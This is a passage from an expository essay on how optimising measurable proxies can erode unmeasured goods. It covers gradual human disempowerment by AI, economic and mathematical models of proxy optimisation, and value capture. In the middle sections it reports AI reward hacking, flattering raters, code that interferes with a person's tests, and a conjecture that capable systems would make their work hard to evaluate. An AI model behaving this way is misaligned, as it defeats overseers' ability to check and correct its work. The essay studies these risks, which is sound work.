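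The same could happen to the state. Crime and petty corruption might fall while tax revenue rose. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens would find it harder to understand or challenge the results. In culture, AI systems that choose and pass on stories and ideas might favour those that are easy for AI to process.

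The numbers in this account are mostly true, whereas in Christiano's, reported crime falls because the police have hidden it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where crime really falls and the economy really grows, but something that neither figure measures is lost. The English appointments target caused the same kind of loss.

The loss would be partly visible. Statistical offices already publish the share of income that goes to workers, and a fall from 60% to 10% would be widely reported. Kulveit and colleagues propose further indicators, including AI's share of GDP. But a falling labour share may not mean falling influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies still seek their votes.

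Oil-rich states provide a partial test, because oil revenue can make their governments less dependent on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as places where rulers can more easily ignore citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, although Norway, like every other country so far, still needs their work.

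Part of the disagreement is about values, and better statistics would not resolve it. Kulveit and colleagues would consider it an enormous loss if people had no influence over what became of their society, even if they lived long, pleasant lives and living standards never fell below today's. Someone who values influence only for what it brings would disagree.

### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly do anything. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People have organised before when new machines threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike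 in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites.

He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies tightly. He expects AI to spread at different speeds under these systems and to meet different kinds of opposition. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people bring about because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. For instance, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could produce a political movement strong enough to stop AI development.

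Jedlička makes a good case against treating disempowerment as automatic, but his evidence that resistance would succeed is weaker. He acknowledges that the Luddites and the threshing-machine rioters had little lasting effect, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, arguing that governments could use AI to predict and suppress it, and that automated police would not refuse orders as human officers sometimes do.

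The Luddites also knew what they were losing, because a weaver could see the loom and count his wages. People are less likely to organise over a loss that none of them can measure, or that each of them thinks is just their own bad luck.

### Machine-made categories

Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, suggest that AI makes private misfortunes of this kind more common. Farrell is the political scientist who defended Scott against DeLong, and Fourcade is a sociologist. By "high-tech modernism" they mean using machine learning to sort people and things and to decide who gets what. They think it comes from the same wish for control as Scott's high modernism, but its categories work differently.

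Most people know which of a state's few, fixed categories they belong to. Netflix, by contrast, sorts its viewers into more than 2,000 groups that have no everyday names, and moves them between groups according to what they watch. A viewer with unusual tastes might cause the system to create a new group. Farrell and Fourcade accept that machine learning discards much less information than the old bureaucracies did.

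This weakens the claim that an AI manager sees only crude categories. It is weaker evidence that such a manager would protect what the old categories left out, because a detailed picture of people can serve a very simple goal. Farrell and Fourcade point out that social media companies use algorithms to keep people scrolling and that Amazon uses them to sell things. Netflix could divide its viewers into two million groups and still judge every recommendation by hours watched.

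American lending shows how the new categories affect people's ability to object. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly Black ones, a practice called redlining. Anyone who looked at the map could see it, and residents could campaign together. After lawmakers banned open discrimination in the 1970s, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and some later added machine learning that uses weak clues such as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. Applicants rejected by such a system may not know why, or who else it has rejected for the same reason. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial gaps can persist in these scores and are harder to see.

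Automated decisions are in one way easier to test than human ones. An investigator with access to a lender's software can feed it thousands of invented applicants who differ only in race or address, which nobody can do with a bank manager. Whether automated decisions are harder to challenge depends largely on who has the right to test them, so it may vary by country. The economist William Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, likewise observes that the concept of high-tech modernism seems to fit advanced and more or less liberal economies, and that it should take more account of the limits of machine learning.

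Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier (2024) argue in *Seeing Like a Data Structure* that software uses the same simplifications Scott described, only faster and in more places. People adapt to it much as French householders adapted to the tax on windows. Restaurants call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to match what people type into map searches, and songwriters move the chorus closer to the start to suit Spotify's algorithm.

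Raghavan and Schneier identify one important change in who can read the record. Prussian officials simplified the forest so that they could understand it themselves. Today one program can sort raw data into categories and another can act on those categories without any person looking at either step. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that the world becomes legible to a machine but not to the person in charge. If so, a manager could have far more information than a Prussian forester had, yet understand less of what she manages.

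They also claim that rigid systems for running society were always bound to fail. That is too strong, because standard records helped fight cholera and smallpox.

### The objection from language models

Christiano wrote his post in early 2019, when language models could barely keep a story consistent for a page. Today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about things nobody has measured. If someone asks a current model how a police force could cut reported crime without preventing any, it will suggest turning complainants away and recording burglaries as lost property, and explain why residents would object. A health service could therefore ask an AI system to "make it easy to see a doctor" without having to substitute a target for the share of patients seen within 48 hours.

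Jan Kulveit, later a lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered a related reason for hope in the comments on the 2019 post. Human values might consist of fairly simple goals combined with a rich understanding of the world. If so, a system with a similar understanding could represent what people care about even if its goals were easy to measure. He said he did not know whether this was true, or whether it would hold as systems became more powerful.

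The objection seriously weakens the claim that AI cannot represent unmeasured goods. Its strength depends first on what people have written down. Scott's farmers held much of their knowledge in memory and practical skill, and the people who know a place best often don't publish. A model may represent the general fact that villagers value their woods but lack information about what a particular village gets from its own.

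Whether AI would pursue what can be measured also depends on whether a model acts on what it knows. After a model has learned from text, developers adjust its behaviour with scores. These often come from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. For programming, the score can be based on whether the code passes a set of tests. A model could understand that flattery is not help and still learn to flatter if raters liked it. Christiano gives the example of a system that writes code to interfere with the tests a person will run on it. Such a system would need to know what the person wanted in order to work out what she would check.

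Developers can reply that scoring methods are improving. They can have one language model grade another against criteria written in plain English, such as whether an answer would leave the user better informed. A hospital could have a model read 10,000 letters of complaint and estimate how hard it is to book an appointment, a task that would have taken clerks months. This makes it possible to measure some goods that previously went unmeasured. The grade is still a proxy, however, and a model trained against it for long enough may learn to produce answers that score well for reasons other than their quality. Experiments would be needed to find out how soon that happens.

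Experiments on a model can't show what its owners will ask it to do. A streaming company could use a language model to predict which films its customers will be glad to have watched, and still recommend whatever keeps them watching longest if that brings in more advertising revenue. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues would apply even if AI models understood human values perfectly, so long as companies and governments no longer needed people to do the work.

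## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete measure

Mathematical models can show which assumptions lead measurement to do harm, but not how often it does. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an early model of this kind to explain why most employees get a fixed wage, even though earlier theory implied that employers would tie pay to results wherever they could measure them. They looked for the explanation in the parts of a job that nobody can measure.

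### A worker with two tasks

One of their main examples is a schoolteacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it does not. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus that rises with her pupils' scores. She decides how hard to work at each task by weighing the bonus against the burden of the extra work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a teacher enjoys some of her work. Without a bonus, she will still run class discussions until one more would be a chore. If a bonus leads her to do extra test preparation, she has less energy left, reaches that point sooner and runs fewer discussions.

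Suppose that for each extra hour of test preparation she gives up s hours of discussion. If the school values an hour of preparation at p and an hour of discussion at d, the extra hour is worth only p − s × d overall. The best bonus is then:

bonus = (p − s × d) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × k)

Here r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, σ² is how much luck affects the scores, and k is higher the less she responds to money. The denominator is never less than 1, so it can only shrink the bonus, but the numerator can be negative, which makes the bonus negative.

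Suppose an hour of preparation is worth 1 and an hour of discussion is worth 3. If the teacher gives up 12 minutes of discussion for each hour of preparation, the numerator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the school should offer a modest bonus. If she gives up half an hour, the numerator is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the school would like her to do less test preparation than she would without a bonus. Rewarding low scores isn't a practical way to achieve this, because any teacher could produce them deliberately, so the best bonus is zero.

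Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the job finished on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If each hour spent on finishing on time is an hour taken from those qualities, any bonus for punctuality will lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. A careless job is worth nothing to this homeowner, so the best contract is a fixed fee, even though the completion date is easy to measure.

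### Substitutes and complements

The sign of s depends on how the tasks affect each other. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the terms the same way. Test preparation and discussion could be complements, making s negative, if pupils who have learned more vocabulary are easier to teach in a discussion. If s is −0.2, the top of the fraction rises to 1.6, so the school should offer a larger bonus than if it cared only about basic skills, and the pupils would get more discussion as well as higher scores.

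The model therefore gives no general reason to expect that rewarding a measure will harm the rest of a job. Supporters and opponents of test-based pay could both accept the model and disagree only about the value of s, which economists have since tried to estimate in schools, clinics and factories. When the British Medical Association blamed a shortage of doctors for the booking problems in English general practice, it was in effect explaining why s was high.

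An employer who suspects that s is high has options besides dropping the bonus. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) suggests splitting the job so that one worker does everything that is easy to measure, for a strong bonus, and another does the rest for something close to a fixed wage. A school, for example, might have specialist teachers of social skills and not judge them by test results. Employers can also restrict how workers use their time, which he thinks is the reason for many of the bureaucratic rules that employees complain about.

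The lecture also covers measures that people can raise without doing anything useful. Some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo were under pressure to sell more products to each customer, and opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties. Unlike those worthless sales figures, the teacher's test scores may be entirely accurate.

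### AI agents in place of workers

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computing time, among many qualities of its work. A score covers only some of those qualities. The system's behaviour gives the score a weight of λ, a number between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to what the developer wants. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0, the system puts less effort than the developer would choose into the qualities that the score omits.

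They conclude that reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits gaps in its score, is a permanent feature of such training that developers cannot fix. The system puts too little effort into the things nobody scores, but those things need not get worse, because in this model a system with more computing time does more of everything. A programming assistant might put less effort into readability than its developer would like and still write more readable code every year.

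Wang and Huang also argue that the problem will grow. Each tool that developers give an AI system adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that the system might combine. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run only one check per tool would cover at most 18% of them with 10 tools and 2% with 100.

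One possible response is to have a single grader read the whole record of the system's work and judge it overall. In Wang and Huang's model, the developer's true goal is one number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Their objection that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback is therefore weak. The score needs to respond to everything the developer cares about, and a language model that reads the full record may come closer to that than a long list of separate checks.

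They also conjecture, without a full proof, that beyond some level of ability a system would gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. More ability could then leave the developer worse off.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens to the world when a machine pursues an incomplete goal for as long as it can. The model leaves out the worker's motives.

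In the model, the world is described by a list of attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of those resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. Someone gives the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the service pursues a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, and can reduce the other two attributes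 to zero, it will end up with about 7 for each of the two it counts, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and it eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

By their Theorem 1, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the machine had settled on a state in which some attribute missing from the proxy was above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. Using those resources on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the machine had not finished optimising.

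This argument requires every attribute to compete with every other for resources. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that all goods are substitutes. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to the soil in the German forests, because fertile soil and timber are complements in the long run. A forester who maximised timber over several centuries would have looked after the soil. The theorem does apply to grazing, because the same forester would still have had reason to keep out villagers' cattle wherever they ate young trees.

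### When the result is bad

An attribute at its lowest permitted level may still be acceptable. If the law required every doctor's practice to keep a quarter of its appointments for advance booking, a practice that cared only about quick appointments would cut advance booking to a quarter but no further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome in Theorem 1 may not be worse than the alternatives.

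Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which it must be. The theorem concerns the set of affordable states of the world whose true value is at least a given level, ignoring the floors. If this set is compact for every level, however low, then pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value below the given level, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, a machine could pursue at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

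A set is compact if it includes its edge and does not extend to infinity. A disc with its rim is compact, but the area north of the equator on an endless flat map is not. Here, compactness means that nobody can keep changing the world in the same direction forever without either exceeding the available resources or making the world bad. This is likely if each good is worth less, or takes more resources to provide, the more of it people already have. For example, the tenth hour of video someone watches in a day adds little to their life but takes as much time as the first.

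The proof builds on the previous one. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with at least the chosen level of value, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, slightly reducing an attribute missing from the proxy frees resources to increase one the proxy includes. This raises the proxy score above the maximum, so the new state must fall below the chosen level of value. A machine that keeps raising the proxy score will eventually pass that maximum, and every state it reaches afterwards will fall below the chosen level.

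### Neth's worked example

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tests these theorems on a case small enough to work out by hand. The two goods could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither good can fall below 0, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can be no more than 20. Each additional unit of a good uses more resources than the last, so going from 1 to 2 units of happiness uses 2 units of resources, while going from 3 to 4 uses 8.

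The table gives the most happiness the budget allows at each level of beauty. The last row applies only if beauty can fall below zero.

| Beauty (y) | Highest affordable happiness (x) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |

Suppose the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 6. These use 16 of the 20 units in the budget. If the optimiser first spends the remaining 4 on happiness, happiness rises to 3.58 and true value to 6.58. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and true value falls to about 4.25.

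If the world starts with 2 units of each, true value is only 4, and the same process leaves people slightly better off at 4.25. But an optimiser that used up the spare budget first would have passed through a state worth 6. A before-and-after comparison would make this look like a success, even though people missed most of the gain they could have had.

Allowing beauty to fall to −5 lowers true value to about −0.68, and the last five units of that fall raise happiness by only about 0.07. Someone who watched only happiness would see it rise at every step, but by less each time. The shrinking gains would be a useful warning here, but gains can also shrink when nothing is going wrong.

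### Neth's objections and his replacement conditions

Neth uses an example that satisfies the compactness condition to argue that compactness is in one way too weak, because it did not prevent the gain from 4 to 4.25. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough, and in the real world the floor may not be that low.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we rescaled the true values in the example to lie between 0 and 1, keeping every state in the same order, the optimiser would make the same choices and people who started with 3 units of each good would still end up worse off. But every feasible state would now be worth at least 0, even those with beauty at minus a million, so the set of states worth at least 0 would be unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth thinks a good account of the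 harm should not depend on whether value has a lower limit.

He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state where true value is highest, at least one good missing from the proxy is above its floor. Since Theorem 1 puts all the missing goods at their floors, pursuing the proxy then cannot lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some missing good is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the current state. Pursuing the proxy to the end must then leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

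In the example, Minimal Balance holds whatever the starting state, because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 units of each good, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Actual Balance fails if the world starts with 2 units of each.

These conditions also assume less about value than Compactness, which makes sense only if value has something like a numerical scale. Actual Balance requires only that we can rank states as better or worse, and Minimal Balance requires only that we know which are best. This matters because people who worry about unmeasured goods often doubt that value is a quantity.

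Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Anyone who accepts that losing a good would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved, already has most of the case against a measure that would eliminate that good. But the condition turns a general worry into a specific question about each measure. For the English appointments target, the question is whether a service with no advance booking, but with a doctor available to everyone within two days, would be worse than the service patients had before. Parents with jobs might well think so, though someone with a sick baby might not.

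Neth also suggests comparing the harm with what it would take to avoid it. In his example, someone who knew the true goal could reach 6.64, about 2.4 more than by pursuing happiness alone. It would be worth sacrificing up to that difference to learn the true goal and pursue it.

### Changing the proxy and stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their machine would do no harm if it could leave everything outside the proxy unchanged. With beauty held at 3, any gain in happiness is a real gain, and the machine stops at 3.58. But it is hard to write a rule that holds a long list of attributes fixed when nobody has identified many of them.

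Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy as the machine works. At each stage, people choose the attributes for which a little more of their resources would currently do the most good. They have the machine pursue those briefly, then choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this raises true value at every stage if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. If it can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a large amount of a good missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in the proxy. The two approaches can be combined so that the machine trades only between the attributes that currently matter most and least, and leaves the rest alone. This eventually leads to the best possible state.

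Neth mainly objects that people would need knowledge they lacked when they chose a proxy. They would have to be able to measure any attribute that might enter the proxy and know how much each adds to true value. With that knowledge, they would hardly need a proxy. He still accepts that changing the proxy sometimes helps and that using several at once can reduce the damage, although all of them might omit the same good.

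In practice, people change proxies with much less information. The British government learned of one neglected good from the televised complaint about appointments, and it acted without knowing how patients valued everything. Such a correction has no mathematical guarantee, and it depends on somebody noticing the loss and being able to complain.

Neth has more hope for what he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they can find and stop if things start to get worse. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. In his example, people following this rule would have stopped at a value of about 6.58 from the better starting point and 6 from the worse one. He finds this approach plausible for public policy, and also for AI as long as the systems let people switch them off.

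But people may not be able to tell whether life is getting better overall when much of what matters to them has no measure. Even if they can, the change may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. The effects may also arrive late. The owner of a Saxon spruce plantation would have had to change course decades before the timber yields gave him any reason to.

The fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for some jobs avoids these difficulties. Pay never depends on the measure, so workers have no financial reason to optimise it, and nobody has to notice a decline early enough to act. But the employer also loses any benefit a bonus would have brought.

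### Speed, uncertainty and goods that rise together

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, and Neth's versions of them, describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes. They apply equally to a measure that would ruin something in a month and one that would take ten thousand years. Neth accepts this limit but thinks it would be foolish to count on everyone being dead before the harm arrives. Christiano's point that computers can try far more strategies than people is a reason to expect faster movement towards the end state, but it does not follow from the theorems. The theorems also do not explain why a loss would stay hidden or cover when people would find out about it. In these models, a good declines as soon as the optimiser takes resources from it.

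Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also assumes that the machine can predict the effect of each change exactly and that the proxy measures the attributes it covers without error. Other researchers have modelled the opposite case, in which a score equals true value plus some error and people pick whatever scores highest.

Suppose a company hires the top scorer on an online test from a larger and larger pool of applicants. If ability and the test's error both follow a bell curve, applicants with higher scores have more ability on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give a formula for how much more in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If ability has three times the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, about three quarters of each extra point at the top reflects real ability. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" because the hire's ability keeps rising as the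 pool grows, even though the score barely helps to tell who is better among the very highest scorers.

Now suppose that a few applicants have found ways to cheat that can add almost any number of points. Such errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In a large enough pool, the top scorer will almost certainly have cheated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if such errors are unrelated to true value, and extreme enough compared with it, very strong selection does no better on average than choosing at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which true value falls to its minimum because the largest errors tend to go with the lowest true values, as they might if weak applicants cheated most.

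The shape of the errors therefore matters a lot, but people rarely know it for the measures they use. These models describe misleading scores, the failure that Goodhart's law covers. Neth's example is different because its measure of happiness is exactly right throughout.

The most important omission is that improving one good can also improve another, which could reverse the result. Wang and Huang accept that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a system's effort to improve a measured one. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the score covers only accuracy. They argue that free-riding weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured qualities are not perfectly tied to the measured ones.

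Neth warns that such links often break when someone optimises the measure. The number of books a library lends is a fair guide to how much people read, until the library halves the loan period and counts every renewal as a new loan. The link between timber and soil is more durable, because trees cannot grow for long without nutrients, however the forester is paid. When someone defends a measure on the grounds that everything else improves along with it, the strength of the defence depends on which kind of link they have in mind. A correlation in past data does not show which kind it is, because nobody was trying to raise the measure when the data were collected.

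## Which parts of human welfare resist measurement

For many of the things people care about, nobody has a number that a designer could add to repair a bad score. This problem doesn't arise in models of proxy optimisation, where every good has a number, including the goods that the proxy leaves out. The reasons for the missing numbers vary, so more interviewers or better software would help with some goods but not others.

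### Meaning that depends on local context

People in England once measured land in hides, each being the amount that would support an average family, so a hide covered fewer acres in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave every soldier a hide gave them all about the same living, whereas ten acres each would have left some well off and others hungry. But only someone who knew the local soil, fish and game could say how large a hide was, and a clerk in a distant capital could not check the answer. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes this example from the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that governments inevitably move to measures like the acre as they centralise.

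In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Nguyen uses his own grading to explain what information loses before people outside its original context can use it. He gives each student's essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. He might discuss practical uses of ethical theory with a nursing student or the quality of the prose with a would-be journalist, and he can refer to class discussions. A dean can average ten thousand grades but can't average ten thousand sets of comments, and wouldn't understand many of them. Strangers can use the grade because they can understand it without knowing the student.

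Fixed categories remove more detail. The International Classification of Diseases, which officials use to compile death statistics, has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but for falls in the countryside it has one entry for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks. Officials also prefer rules that give the same result whoever applies them. Any police officer with a breathalyser can apply the American limit of 0.08% blood alcohol, although some drivers are unfit to drive below it and others are fine above it.

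Public accountability also favours what is easy to measure. When members of Congress suspected favouritism in federal arts grants, they required the grants to be judged by ticket sales, which every voter could understand. A specialist's reasons for admiring an experimental play would have meant little to most voters.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that data lose their context only when someone pools them across many people and places. He is right about a patient's own pain diary, which can be as detailed as she likes. But someone who runs a health service has to compare a million patients, and most of the detail disappears in the comparison. Language models also weaken the argument he objects to, since a model could read all ten thousand sets of comments, but it would still not have access to the classroom conversations behind them.

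The same problem affects the targets that developers choose for AI. Nguyen once asked a researcher building a system to make "good art" how the team had defined good art. They had used Netflix data on hours watched. Nguyen objected that this might reward addictiveness. The researcher offered to switch to any large dataset that captured good art better, but Nguyen doubts that one will ever exist.

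### Worth that depends on how something came about

A record of who reached the top of a cliff doesn't distinguish someone who climbed it from someone who took the cable car. *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an excerpt from Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) published by the radio programme Science Friday, describes a friend of his who would finish a route, decide that he had climbed it in an ugly way, and repeat it until the movement felt beautiful. Climbers usually rate themselves by the hardest route they have finished, so the repeat attempts added nothing to his rating.

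Fly-fishing also has a purpose distinct from its goal. In a passage quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026), Nguyen writes that trying to catch fish teaches him to notice when the mayflies hatch and the wild asparagus comes up. A machine that delivered the fish to his door would meet the goal without teaching him to notice these things.

Friendship also depends on its history. A paid companion may listen as patiently as an old friend, and a survey that counted only hours of company would record no loss if the companion replaced the friend.

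Philosophers disagree about how much history matters in itself. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. He expected most to refuse because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Roughly half chose to stay when he told them nothing about the life outside. Some of the reluctance Nozick relied on may therefore be attachment to the life people already have.

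Someone could record part of this history, such as whether a climber used the cable car. Motives are much harder to record, because a diary of a nephew's weekly visits looks the same whether he visits out of affection or for the inheritance.

### Goods with no common scale

Friendship, income and health might each be measurable in some way and still have no common unit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz thought that a slight improvement would not settle the choice, so the careers could not have been equal.

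A sceptic could reply that the person knows too little about the two careers. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) answers this with an example in which someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here because she is the authority on how they taste to her. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet, so the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that people can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal.

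Other philosophers, including John Broome, think vague language explains these cases. Perhaps no fact settles which career is better, just as no fact settles whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Chang warns against concluding too much from the lack of a unit. A lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a life than a slice of pie does, though nobody can say how many times more. We can still make most comparisons without a unit, but we can't calculate a single total. Anyone who adds different goods into one score has to set an exchange rate between them. If they value an evening with friends at £40, a system that maximises the score will give up the evening for £41, even though a person could reasonably choose either.

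Raz made the stronger claim that refusing to trade a friend for money is part of being a friend, and that anyone willing to name a price is incapable of friendship. He concluded that the value of friendship cannot be compared with that of money. Chang disagrees in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. Someone could also refuse the trade because she thinks a friend is worth more than any sum of money, which is itself a comparison.

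### Losses that people get used to

People form adaptive preferences when they unknowingly adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) using Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that such adjustment makes satisfaction a poor guide to the welfare of people who have long been deprived. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did. The widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so Sen did not believe they were healthier. He thought they had learned not to expect good health or to complain about lacking it.

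Doctors can check a claim about health by examining the patient, but an examination can't check a widow's claim that she has all the company she needs.

Adapting to a loss can be a real recovery. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to report their mood at random moments over a week, and found little difference between the groups. The patients may have recovered most of their happiness, and healthy people may exaggerate how bad dialysis would be. Mood may also be the wrong thing to measure, because patients still spend many hours a week attached to a machine and most would prefer working kidneys. A practical test is to offer people what they have lost and see whether they take it, but this works only while someone can still provide it.

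### Effects that take years to appear

A pastor told Nguyen that his church had started a leaderboard of monthly baptisms. The pastor found himself preparing popular sermons to raise his number and paying less attention to his congregation's long-term spiritual development. Even a church that wanted to reward spiritual growth would have had to wait decades to see the result.

Early measures can also mislead. In the 1960s the Perry Preschool study in Michigan gave 58 children from poor families about two years of good preschool teaching and compared them with 65 similar children who had none. The first group's lead in IQ scores mostly disappeared within a few years of starting school, which made the programme look like a failure. But by age 40 the first group were earning more and had fewer arrests than the second.

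Researchers can look for early signs that predict the later benefit, but they need a previous generation to test them on. The signs may stop predicting it if schools or jobs have changed since then. Developers of machine-learning systems have the same difficulty. Nguyen describes software that predicts "student success" using targets that college administrators chose, such as graduation and drop-out rates. He points out that nobody has a large dataset showing which students became wiser or more curious because of their education.

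### Goods that change when someone measures them

In experiments that the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin published in 2016, people who could see a count of their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less. Counting made a pleasant activity feel more like work. If people walked partly for enjoyment, walking lost some of its value to them even as their step count rose.

Rankings can change what institutions try to do. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank American law schools, some schools concentrated on legal research, others on corporate work, and others on serving poor communities nearby. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that most schools gave up these distinctive missions because of the ranking. It depended heavily on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs, so a school that spent its effort on the local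 community fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Because the ranking put every school on one scale, no school could rise by being different, and none had a reason to preserve the variety.

### Value capture

The schools were responding to incentives, and their staff may still have believed in the old missions. Nguyen thinks the effect on applicants was worse. They used to choose a school by visiting, talking to people and working out what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most seemed to assume that the goal was to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

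Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified version of a value, often a number, replaces the richer original. It happens when a person or group has rich and subtle values, or is still forming them, their surroundings, usually an institution, present a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions unchanged. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners because they had not reached their daily step target.

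A person can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who follows a step counter for three months, then stops if she feels no better, is still judging the proxy by her own idea of health. A person can also be captured without openly giving up the old value. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth but judge each of his papers by its citation count. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and a survey of the academic's values would not detect it.

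People accept these substitutes partly because numbers are clear and make choices easy to justify to others. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim when it is easy to take in, even if the only change is a more readable typeface. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, a ranking of countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining how much it simplified. Governments mostly ignored the report and competed to rank higher, although there was no reward for doing well.

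Nguyen's account of the harm draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argued that people discover what suits them by living with a goal and noticing whether they feel interested or bored. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder routes and happy when he tried to climb elegantly. Another climber might find the opposite. An institution's measure has to be the same for everyone, so individuals cannot adjust it to suit themselves, and improving the measure would not change that. Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong. Many people buy step counters because they want the motivation, and he thinks this benefit may outweigh the loss of fit.

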